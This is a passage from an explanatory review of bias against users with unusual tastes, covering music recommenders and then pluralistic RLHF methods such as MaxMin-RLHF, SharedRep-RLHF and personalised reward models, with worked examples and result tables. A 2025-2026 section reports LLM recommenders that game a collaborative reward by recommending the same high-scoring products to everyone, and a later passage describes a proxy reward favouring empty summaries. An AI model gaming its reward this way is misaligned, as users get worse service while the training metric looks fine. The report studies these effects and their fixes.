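The study measured both popularity bias, where a recommender shows popular artists too often, and mainstream bias, where it serves people with common tastes better than others. *Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) points out that measuring popularity bias reveals little about how well a system serves different groups of people. If a service replaced half its hits with obscure artists picked at random, it would reduce its popularity bias without serving Dev any better.

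Overly popular recommendations and larger errors often occur together. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) compared users who favour obscure items with users who favour popular ones. An algorithm based on similar users recommended films to the first group that were on average 64% more popular than those they had watched, compared with 20% for the second group. Errors were also larger for the first group.

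The pattern did not hold on Last.fm. For listeners who favoured obscure music, recommended artists were 52% more popular than the artists in their histories, compared with 80% for listeners who favoured hits, yet the first group still had the larger errors. Kowald suspects this is because the popularity measure counts each artist once, however many times a person has played it.

### Remedies from 2021 to 2024

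Researchers first tried to give the recommender more information about each person. In *Leave No User Behind*, Li and colleagues started from a model that predicts star ratings from the text of people's reviews, so it can use what a person writes even when no other user has similar tastes. On Amazon's digital music data, its typical error was 0.91 stars, compared with 1.05 for matrix factorisation, and predictions improved most for the users with the largest errors.

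They then added a component that had to reconstruct each user's reviews from the model's compressed description of that user, to keep training from discarding what made a person unusual. On the music data, errors fell by a further 0.01 to 0.02 stars for the middle 80% of users but rose by about 0.02 stars for the worst-served 10%. Errors for this worst-served group rose in all three datasets tested. They accept this loss because, they argue, hardly any system based on collaborative filtering could serve these people well. The approach also doesn't help listeners who never write reviews.

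A second approach weights a model's errors differently for different users during training. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2023), in *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation via Cost-sensitive Learning*, first trained a model normally and measured how well it served each user. They then retrained it, giving the worst-served user up to 80 times the weight of the best-served one. For comparison, they also tried giving extra weight to users whose histories were unlike other people's.

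The table shows the results for Amazon's digital music data with the strongest weighting. The score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the items a person chose appear nearer the top of the list.

| Users, by quality of the original recommendations | Original score | Change when weighted by poor service | Change when weighted by unusual history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served fifth | 0.23 | +5.5% | +3.7% |
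| Second fifth | 0.27 | +4.0% | +0.9% |
| Middle fifth | 0.31 | +2.0% | −1.8% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.38 | −0.2% | −5.1% |
| Best-served fifth | 0.53 | −5.2% | −10.6% |

Weighting users by how poorly they were served left the overall average unchanged and closed about 13% of the gap between the top and bottom fifths. Weighting them by how unusual their histories were lowered the average by 4%, apparently because many people with unusual histories were already getting good recommendations. Results varied between datasets. On beer reviews, weighting by poor service helped only the bottom fifth and lowered the overall score by 2.5%.

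The users who gained did not necessarily have unusual tastes. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Li, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, also sorts users by how much their histories differed from those of others. By this measure, the most unusual fifth of the digital music users gained only 0.2%, though the equivalent group in a film dataset gained 3.1%. Some of the 5.5% gain may also be a statistical artefact, since users selected for their poor results under one model will tend to do slightly better under any other.

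In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (2024), Pan, Zhu and colleagues attributed mainstream bias to two causes. First, data from people with different tastes doesn't help predict a person's choices and can make the predictions worse, as happened to Dev. Second, a model learns different users' tastes at different speeds. In their example, accuracy peaked after about 60 passes through the training data for the most mainstream users, but took nearly 300 for the least mainstream. A developer who stops training when average accuracy peaks may stop too early for the least mainstream users.

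The TALL method addresses each cause. It trains 100 "expert" models together and blends their predictions differently for each user. An expert's share of the blend is proportional to exp(1/loss), where the loss is its error on some of that user's choices held back from training. With two experts whose losses were 0.5 and 1, the first would get 73% of the blend and the second 27%. To handle the different speeds, TALL gives more weight during training to users whose errors are still falling quickly.

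On film data, TALL raised nDCG over a single standard model by 17% for the least mainstream fifth of users and by 4% for the most mainstream fifth. On Amazon's data for CDs and vinyl, both groups gained about 26%, so the absolute gap in nDCG between them grew from 0.050 to 0.062. TALL runs 100 models instead of one. An earlier method trained a separate model for every user, or 6,040 models for the film data, and still did slightly worse than TALL for the least mainstream group.

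### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Kowald (2025) still found the gap in music, films and anime, but using two long-established algorithms. Many newer recommenders are sequential, meaning they predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. *BiCoRec* (2025) tested several, and all did much better for users whose next choice was a popular item. On music data, the paper's own model improved nDCG for the other users by 25% over the best existing model, but did not close the gap.

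Adding more data from certain kinds of users also helps. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) added different kinds of users to the training data and measured the effect. Very active users with niche tastes were among the most valuable, improving one measure of accuracy for niche users by up to 10%. They also helped the user base as a whole more than any other kind of user. This fits the example of Dev, who mostly needs other folk fans in the data.

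*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) also found popularity bias in language models used as recommenders. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed how training can make recommendations more uniform. They took small language models that already recommended products and trained them further by reinforcement learning, using scores from a collaborative filtering model as the reward. This resembles the last step of RLHF, except that the reward is personalised.

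In one test on Amazon beauty products, the number of different products the language model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. The share of users whose actual next product appeared in their top ten recommendations barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%, so a developer watching that figure would have missed the drop in variety. Across four such tests, the number of different products ranked first fell by 36% to 80%. For users whose next product had medium popularity, successful recommendations fell by 9% to 56%.

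When the collaborative filtering model ranked the beauty products directly, it put 3,407 different ones first, so its own rankings were not uniform. Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way its scores combine a product's average score across users with how far a particular user's score departs from that average. A language model can earn a high reward from the average alone by recommending the same high-scoring products to everyone.

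The simplest correction tested subtracts each product's average score from its score for a given user. Suppose one product scores 8 on average and 9 for a particular user, while another scores 2 on average and 6 for that user. The original reward favours the first product, by 9 to 6, but the corrected reward favours the second, by 4 to 1. This correction raised the number of different beauty products ranked first to 1,830, while the share of successful recommendations slipped to 8.1%. A second version, which also adjusts for how much each product's scores vary between users, made successful recommendations of middling products 1.3 to 2.8 times as common as under the original reward. All these tests used shopping data rather than music data.

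Newer systems don't always lean towards hits, however. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors are at Amazon Music, compares the popularity of each user's recommendations with that of the user's own history. It looks at the whole spread as well as the average, because someone who loves both chart hits and obscure recordings would be badly served by a list of moderately popular songs. On three of four datasets, covering films and beer, a widely used sequential recommender suggested items that were less popular than its users' past choices. On the fourth, which covers visits to places in Tokyo, the popularity of its suggestions matched that of past choices well.

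A general push towards obscure items would have made those three cases worse. Schirmer and colleagues instead adjust the model's internal activity as it produces recommendations, which shifts each user's list towards more or less popular items depending on that user's estimated mismatch. This improved the match with little loss of accuracy and without retraining the model. But the method corrects only the popularity of the items, so a folk fan could still get metal that is as obscure as the folk they like.

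### Testing on past listening

Nearly all of these results come from offline tests, in which researchers hide part of a person's history and check whether the recommender can predict it. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, compared this kind of test with people's own opinions. They had language models write short descriptions of the musical tastes of 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer, based on what each had played. The participants rated how well the descriptions fitted them, without knowing which were their own.

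People with obscure tastes recognised themselves in the descriptions about as well as people with mainstream tastes did. But predictions of listening based on those descriptions were more accurate for people who preferred popular tracks. Participants' ratings were only weakly related to accuracy in this offline test. The sample was small and came from a single company, but the results suggest either that a system can describe an unusual listener fairly well and still recommend poorly, or that the offline test is a poor measure of recommendation quality.

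There is good reason to doubt the test, because it can only score music the person has come across, often through a recommender. In their 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues followed common practice and treated every item a user had not interacted with as irrelevant. If Dev's service has never played him the second folk singer, the test will mark a new recommender wrong for suggesting her. Plays are also an imperfect sign of enjoyment, and this problem is more serious in social media feeds.

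The test can miss the people a recommender serves worst. Someone who would love folk but has only been offered pop will have a mainstream listening history. Researchers would put that person in the high-mainstreaminess group and count accurate predictions of more pop as good service. One of the Deezer participants was sad that the descriptions left out Carioca funk and Afrobeat, which the participant loved but seldom streamed "because I don't know how to find good tracks for these genres".

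Others may leave the service. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models a platform with a majority group and a niche group. Members of both groups visit more often when the recommendations suit them and less often when they don't. The recommender adapts quickly to whoever is visiting, while people change their habits slowly. If the majority's share of users is above a threshold, the niche group eventually stops visiting. This may raise the platform's average accuracy. For example, if recommendations succeed 30% of the time for four-fifths of users and 10% for the rest, the average is 26%, and it rises to 30% once the rest have left.

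A service could learn more by playing people music outside their usual recommendations and asking what they think. Kowald lists online studies with real users as future work.

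## Training for the worst-served group: MaxMin-RLHF

Some remedies for music recommenders gave extra weight to the listeners a model served worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies an extreme version of this idea to chatbots. The method groups raters who judge answers in similar ways and fits a separate reward model to each group. It then trains one chatbot to raise the score of whichever group currently has the lowest. This goal comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off member rather than average utility.

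### The impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues first prove that a single reward model must misjudge a distinctive group. They use total variation distance to measure how much two groups' preferences differ. For a choice between two answers, this is the gap between the groups' probabilities of choosing the first. In the first pooling example, the majority preferred answer A with probability 0.9 and the minority with probability 0.2, so the distance is 0.7.

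Let η be a group's share of the comparisons and ε be how much farther the group lies from some reference group than any other group does. The proof shows that the pooled preferences differ from the group's own by at least ε(1 − η). With only two groups, ε is the whole distance between them, so the minority's error in that example is at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, the same as before.

The rest of the proof shows how this error affects the chatbot. The reward model's parameters must differ from those that fit the group by at least ε(1 − η)/(4D), where D limits the size of the numerical features that describe an answer. The pooled chatbot therefore serves the group less well than one trained on the group's own reward model. The lower bound on this loss grows with ε and with 1 − η, and shrinks as the penalty for drifting from the starting model increases. The paper's final formula uses ε(1 − η) where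 the derivation requires its square, so the correct bound is weaker than the printed one, though it depends on the same quantities.

The proof assumes unlimited data and scores that are linear in fixed features. It also requires one group to be the most distant from the others. If three groups all differ from one another by the same amount, ε is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem compares a single chatbot with one built for one group alone. No single chatbot can match that for both groups when their preferences are opposite. MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single chatbot, and the theorem doesn't show that it would do better.

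### Sorting raters and training the chatbot

Preference datasets seldom record which group a rater belongs to, so the method infers it from the rater's choices using expectation-maximisation. The developer fixes the number of groups in advance and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the group whose model gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices taken together. It then refits each model to the comparisons made by its group's members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

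Suppose a rater has made ten choices, and one model gives each choice a probability of 0.7 while another gives each 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.028 for the first model and 0.001 for the second, so the rater clearly belongs with the first. After a single choice, the comparison would be 0.7 to 0.5, which is weak evidence. The method therefore needs several choices from each person, but the Chatbot Arena votes averaged fewer than three per person.

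Training then looks for the chatbot that maximises

(lowest average score of any group, by that group's own reward model) − w × (drift from the starting model),

where w is the weight of the penalty. In practice, the algorithm scores the current chatbot's answers with every group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average, and makes one reinforcement learning update to raise that group's score. If another group has fallen to the bottom by the next round, the next update favours that one.

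### How the two rules choose

Suppose 80% of a company's chatbot users are beginners and 20% are specialists. The company has three candidate chatbots. One gives plain explanations, one gives technical ones, and one gives a plain summary followed by technical detail.

| Chatbot | Utility for beginners | Utility for specialists | Average utility | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
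| Summary and detail | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Technical | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |

The average rule picks the plain chatbot, and the max-min rule picks the one with a summary and detail. Switching from the plain chatbot to the other lowers each beginner's score by 3 and raises each specialist's by 5.

The average rule favours the plain chatbot as long as beginners make up more than 62.5% of users. The max-min rule doesn't take group size into account, so it makes the same choice whether specialists are 20% of users or 0.1%.

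### The first experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues began by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Simulated raters supplied the comparisons, with an 80% majority preferring positive reviews and a 20% minority preferring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone.

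The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 to simulate the users. They tested three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. In one pair, for example, one group wanted answers a schoolchild could follow, while the other wanted answers only a PhD student could. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. When the groups were the same size, expectation-maximisation assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

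The researchers then varied the proportions of the schoolchild and PhD groups in a single reward model's training data. With equal groups, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At two to one, its accuracy for the minority was 49%, about the same as guessing, and at ten to one it was 42%. Its accuracy for the majority was 72% to 73% at every unequal ratio.

The next table shows the share of comparisons that each trained chatbot won against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge. The first figure in each cell is for the first group named, which is the majority whenever the groups differ in size.

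| Training | Schoolchild / PhD | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for minority users was 10 to 15 points higher than that of chatbots trained on data in which the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal groups, so part of that lead may come from more balanced data. Its lead over chatbots trained on equal groups was 2 to 8 points for the same users. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

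### The case for the egalitarian rule

In an average, small gains for many people can outweigh any loss to a few, provided the few are rare enough. In the college example, low-income students could lose the grant information if they became rarer, even though they would need the money just as much. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose principles that protect its worst-off members. A user who might turn out to be the specialist or the low-income student has a similar reason to prefer max-min.

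In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their comparisons of chatbot answers, then calculated how well each person would fare under different training rules. By their estimate, two alternatives to MaxMin, RLHF and a rule that maximises average utility, would each leave some people worse off than choosing between the answers by coin flip. The calculation describes each answer with only 15 features, so the exact numbers depend on how much those features leave out.

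The majority may lose little under MaxMin-RLHF. In the Tulu2-7B experiments, it served the first group in each pair about as well as ordinary training did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that MaxMin-RLHF makes its rule for combining preferences more explicit than ordinary RLHF does, but cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

### Small groups supply little data

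The rule protects small groups only if their reward models are accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the smaller the minority was, the worse MaxMin-RLHF served it. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came near the majority's.

This happens because the error of a reward model fitted to one group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a group supplied 100 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons, the bound on its model's error is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000. The original impossibility proof assumed unlimited data, so it could not account for this statistical problem.

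SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's comparisons to learn a small set of traits that all groups may care about, such as correctness or brevity. For each group, it then learns only how much weight to give each trait. If 768 numbers describe an answer, a separate reward model for the minority must learn 768 weights from the minority's data. With two shared traits, SharedRep-RLHF mainly has to learn from that data how to divide the weight between them.

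Mukherjee and colleagues prove that each group's error bound now shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. They also prove that, with enough data, fitting the reward models this way serves a group better than fitting them separately whenever the two approaches lead to different chatbots. The proofs assume that a few shared traits account for every group's preferences. If a group cares about something no other group does, the model would still have to learn that trait from that group's own comparisons.

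The simulated groups were designed to share some preferences. In the film review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive tone and 30% to brevity. In the school mathematics task, both groups gave 20% of the weight to correctness. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to step-by-step guidance. The table shows how often each chatbot beat a max-min chatbot trained on the true preferences, as judged by the minority's scoring rule. A score of 50% would mean the two chatbots were equally good.

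| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 20% is a 20-percentage-point gap on the mathematics task with a 5% minority. On film reviews the gain was 1 to 8 points. MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data for its own model and gained less from sharing. But MaxMin-RLHF also did much better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which the theory doesn't predict, so some of these differences may be noise.

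A developer could instead collect more comparisons from the people whose preferences the system models least well. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats this as dividing a limited feedback budget among different kinds of users, and values an improvement according to whom it helps. This requires knowing who those users are before collecting the data.

### Results depend on how groups are drawn

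The max-min rule protects only the groups that the developer has defined. Suppose the company with the beginners and specialists groups its users by age, and every age group contains 80% beginners. The plain chatbot then gives each age group an average utility of 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the chatbot with a summary and detail. The max-min rule now picks the plain chatbot, and the specialists again get a utility of 1.

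Demographic categories seem to be a poor way to define the groups. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Telling the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, but giving it an ID number for the rater helped far more. For people who were not in the training data, the demographic details gave almost no benefit. They had helped mainly with raters whose combination of details was unique and so worked like an ID number.

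Inferring groups from choices avoids this problem, but the groups may be hard to recover. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested PA-RLHF, a method that clusters raters by the answers they prefer and fits a separate reward model to each cluster, much like the first half of MaxMin-RLHF. PA-RLHF has no max-min step, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it.

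The test used 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, with equal numbers preferring concise, detailed and technical answers. Separate reward models raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

| Group, as labelled in the paper | One reward model | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Minority 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
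| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Minority 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The group that had been served best was now served worst, though its accuracy had also risen. The single reward model was a weak baseline because its overall accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. The clusters matched the true groups only partly, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The test supports keeping conflicting preferences apart, but it can't show what happens to a small group, because each of the three simulated groups had 20 raters.

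The lowest group's score also tends to fall as more groups are tested, even if the chatbot serves them all equally well. If its true accuracy is 60% for each of ten groups, and a developer tests 50 comparisons from each, the lowest group will score about 49% on average through chance alone. With two groups, the lower one will average about 56%. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines the same effect in attempts to improve results for the worst group by rewording a language model's prompt. Some of the gains were no larger than chance could produce, and those that held up did not carry over well to other models.

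### People hidden inside a group

A group's score is an average over its members. The specialists' utility of 6 might average 7 for nine in ten of them and −3 for the tenth, who perhaps uses a screen reader that handles technical notation badly. Under the max-min rule, the group counts as well served. Expectation-maximisation does not help this person if the developer has set the number of groups to two, because it assigns everyone to the group that fits them better, even if neither fits well.

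Dividing users into smaller groups would reveal more of these people, but each group would then supply less data, so the lowest score would depend more on chance. The developer would also be more likely to create a group with extreme preferences.

### One group can decide for everyone

Suppose one user in 1,000 gets a utility of 1 from the technical chatbot and 0 from the other two. If that user counts as a group, the max-min rule picks the technical chatbot, because either alternative would give that group 0. This choice raises that user's utility by 1 but lowers average utility from about 8.2 to 3.4.

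A compromise called Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. It would favour the chatbot with a summary and detail over the plain one until beginners reached about 83% of users, compared with 62.5% under the average rule. But *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that one person with a utility of 0 makes the product 0, just as it makes the minimum 0. With the extreme user included, Nash welfare would also pick the technical chatbot.

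*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes matching each group's influence to its share of the population. In the example, the chatbot could give plain answers 80% of the time and technical ones 20%. Beginners would get 8.4 on average and specialists 2.6, while the one user in 1,000 would affect about one answer in 1,000. This limits the power of an extreme group, but specialists would still get an unsuitable answer four times out of five.

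It is also hard to establish which group is worst off, because comparisons determine each group's scores only up to a constant. In the conference version of the SharedRep-RLHF paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) assume that scores are linear to make the groups comparable. In the college example, the max-min rule's choice depends on these constants. The rule favors leaving the grant out, because the lowest utility is then 0 instead of the richer students' −1. If low-income students start 20 points lower because they can't pay for college, everyone's comparisons stay the same, but the low-income students' utilities become −10 with the grant information and −20 without it, so the rule favors mentioning the grant.

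Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the constant by measuring each person's utility relative to what they would get if the chatbot chose at random between two answers. They then maximise average utility subject to a floor, such as nobody doing worse than under random choice. In effect, this gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Setting the floor at the highest level everyone can reach at once gives the max-min rule.

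In tests on the 2,387 people's preferences, a higher floor protected more people but lowered the average. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. A developer can limit the drop by using a lower floor, but has to decide how much harm to allow and to whom. Even with a floor, the chatbot can't give the beginners 10 and the specialists 9 unless it can tell which group is asking.

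## Reward models that adapt to each user

If a chatbot can tell who is asking, it can give beginners plain explanations and specialists technical ones. A personalised reward model makes this possible by using information about the user, along with the prompt, to score each answer, so the same answer can score differently for different people. A developer can then train a chatbot to write answers that score higher for each user, or have it write several answers and show the one that scores highest for the person asking.

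Few users can state all their preferences in words, so most methods infer them from the user's earlier choices.

### From a few choices to a personal score

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) fit one reward model that adjusts to each person through a latent variable, z. This variable is a short list of numbers, with no meanings assigned in advance, that represents the hidden context behind a person's judgements, such as expertise or a taste for brevity.

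A new user first compares a few pairs of answers, much like filling in a survey of two to eight questions. A neural network called the encoder turns these choices into a mean and a spread for each number in z. The system draws a value of z from this distribution and passes it to the reward model together with an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula works as before, except that both scores now depend on z:

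P(A preferred to B, given z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

Suppose z is a single number, equal to 1 for the specialists in the earlier example and −1 for the beginners. If a technical answer scores z and a plain one scores −z, a specialist prefers the technical answer with probability 0.88, and a beginner prefers it with probability 0.12.

If 20% of users are specialists, the estimated probability that a user is a specialist should rise from 20% to 65% after the user chooses one technical answer, and to 99% after three in a row. A beginner is much easier to identify, because choosing a plain answer just once makes it 97% likely that the user is a beginner. People with rare preferences therefore have to supply more evidence before the system adapts to them.

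The developer trains the encoder and the reward model together, and needs to know only which comparisons came from the same rater. The encoder receives several of a rater's comparisons, and the reward model uses the resulting z to predict that rater's choices. Training maximises

average log probability of the raters' choices − λ × (distance between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution).

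The second term, weighted by λ, discourages the encoder from memorising individual raters.

Comparisons don't determine the scale of a user's scores, so different users' scores can have very different scales. This makes it hard to train one chatbot on all of them. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to others. This average is always between 0 and 1, and amounts to a Borda count for one person.

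The researchers tested variational preference learning on simulated users. In one test, half the users chose the more helpful of two answers and half chose the more honest one. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the two groups disagreed. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 50% of the choices, and variational preference learning predicted 75%. With four kinds of user, the figures were 53% and 61%. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions that should reveal most about z, the variable that represents the user's preferences, gave the same performance with half as many questions.

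### Embeddings and prototypes

Li and colleagues, who proved that pooling hurts the smaller group more, also developed a method called P-RLHF. It stores what it learns about each user in an embedding, a list of numbers placed in front of the prompt as though it were extra words. Each embedding is the sum of a part that all users share and a personal offset. Training uses each comparison twice, once with the rater's own embedding and once with the shared part alone. New users get only the shared part, so those with rare tastes start with a chatbot that suits the majority.

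In the test with simulated preferences for long and short summaries, the P-RLHF chatbot wrote long summaries for the seven raters who preferred long ones and nothing for the three who preferred short ones. Li and colleagues count this as the ideal result, because a user who always prefers the shorter text would score an empty one highest. Real people who like short summaries still want a summary, so even a proxy that fits one person perfectly can fail when a system optimises it.

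One version of P-RLHF describes each user as a mixture of a few shared patterns, which reduces the data needed per person. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. In one form of its method, each user has an ideal point, and answers score higher the closer they are to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes learned from everyone's data, so for a new user the system has to learn only the weights. If two prototypes sit at 0 and 10 on a scale of technical detail, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 put a user's ideal point at 7.

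On the task with long and short summaries, PAL predicted 92% of new users' choices after ten comparisons from each. P-RLHF predicted only 55%, but it has no step for learning from a new user's choices. The task also suited PAL, because there were two kinds of user and PAL had two prototypes. No weights could place a user at 12 on the scale of technical detail, so PAL would fail that user much as the music recommender failed the folk fan.

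### When the latent variable collapses

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the latent variable z in variational preference learning often collapses. When this happens, the encoder outputs the same distribution for every user and the reward model does not use z.

The encoder has to compress long texts and sometimes inconsistent choices into a few numbers, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward model can already predict many choices from the text of the answers, and it learns to ignore z. Distinguishing between users then doesn't improve its predictions, and the encoder can reduce the second term of the training objective to zero by outputting a standard normal distribution for everyone, which leaves an ordinary pooled reward model.

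Kim and Kim tested two language models with three values of λ. With four kinds of simulated user, the latent variable collapsed in all six combinations, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as an ordinary reward model's. With two kinds of user, it collapsed only at the lowest λ, where the penalty was weakest, which suggests that too strong a penalty is not the main cause. Even without collapse, accuracy was barely higher than the ordinary model's 62%. Poddar and colleagues had reported a gain of 25 points on a dataset with the same name, but their ordinary model scored only 50%, so the two tests probably used different pairs.

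The remedy pairs each rater with an imaginary opposite who always makes the reverse choice. Kim and Kim observed that a working encoder gives the rater and this opposite means with opposite signs and the same spread, while a collapsed encoder gives both the same mean. They therefore add a training term that penalises the encoder unless the two means point in opposite directions. If a rater's mean is (2, −1), for example, the opposite's should be (−2, 1). An encoder that gives everyone the same output can't meet this requirement. The method also lets z follow more complicated distributions and gives z less influence on the score when a user's preferences are unclear.

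Swap-guided learning did not collapse in any of the tests. It raised accuracy from 57% to 62% with four kinds of user, but by only about one point with two kinds. It makes the reward model use what the encoder has learned, but it can't supply more data about people with rare preferences.

### Accuracy for users with rare preferences

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how well personalised reward models serve users with atypical preferences, using two sets of simulated users. In the first set, Personal-LLM, each of 100 users judged answers by their own weighting of ten existing reward models. The minority was the 15 users whose choices the others agreed with least. In the second set, DSP, each of 500 users always preferred one of five styles. Of these users, 60% preferred an academic style and 25% a business style. The minority was the remaining 15%, split equally among those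 who preferred a literary style, an entertaining style or ordinary text. Every user in both sets supplied 20 comparisons for training.

The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. Group preference optimisation trains a model on many users so that it can adapt to another user from a few examples. The fairness penalty discourages large differences between users during training.

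| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF with fairness penalty | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
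| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Variational preference learning did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model for both groups on both datasets. For the minority group, it did no better than chance on Personal-LLM and much worse than chance on DSP.

A model can do worse than chance on DSP because each pair contains the user's preferred style and one of the other four, picked at random. Suppose a model always ranks the academic and business styles above the other three and guesses among those three. For a literary user, it will be wrong whenever the other answer is academic or business and right half the time otherwise, so its accuracy will be 25%. Variational preference learning scored 31%, close to what a model would score by following only the majority's preferences. Collapse would produce this result, though Zhao and colleagues don't test for it.

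P-RLHF did far better. It reduced the gap between majority and minority users from 47 points to 9 on DSP and from 31 to 19 on Personal-LLM, so the way a model represents its users matters a great deal.

The minority users supplied as many comparisons as anyone else, but few other users resembled them. Academic users contributed 6,000 of DSP's 10,000 training comparisons, while users of each rare style contributed 500. Training minimizes the total error across all comparisons, so the model's shared parameters mostly fit the common styles. Zhao and colleagues also note that some users supply fewer or less consistent comparisons, which makes their training signal weaker and more erratic. That may well be true of real people, but these simulated users all chose with perfect consistency, so rarity alone can produce a large gap.

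### Combining specialists in one model

PAFO begins with a personalised model trained on data from all users, which serves the majority best. The developer copies it for each minority group and trains the copy further on that group's comparisons. Each copy then works well for its own group and badly for others. On DSP, this further training raised accuracy for the minority from 70% to 83% but reduced it for the majority from 78% to 49%.

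The developer then trains one final model on everyone's comparisons, a process called distillation. For each comparison, the final model learns both from the user's choice and from the probability that the specialist for that user's group gives to it:

loss = α × (Bradley–Terry loss) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the specialist's probability)

If the literary specialist gives a user's choice a probability of 0.9, the second part of the loss is smallest when the final model also gives it 0.9. The specialist has learned from the whole group, so its probability can contain more information than a single choice does. The developer needs group labels only during training. In use, the final model receives the user's embedding and a few past choices. Matching each user with the right specialist appears to be essential, because accuracy for the minority on DSP did not improve when the final model learned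 only from the majority's specialist.

PAFO was the most accurate method in the table for minority users, nearly 5 points above P-RLHF on both datasets. But the specialists had gained 16 points on Personal-LLM and 13 on DSP, so the final model kept only about a third of the improvement. Minority users would still be better off with their own model if the developer knew which group they belonged to.

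Reweighting the minority's errors is much simpler than PAFO and nearly as accurate for the minority. On the minority's 300 test comparisons in Personal-LLM, PAFO got 225 right and reweighting got 220, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On DSP, PAFO was 1.7 points more accurate for the minority, and reweighting lowered accuracy for the majority by 2 points relative to P-RLHF.

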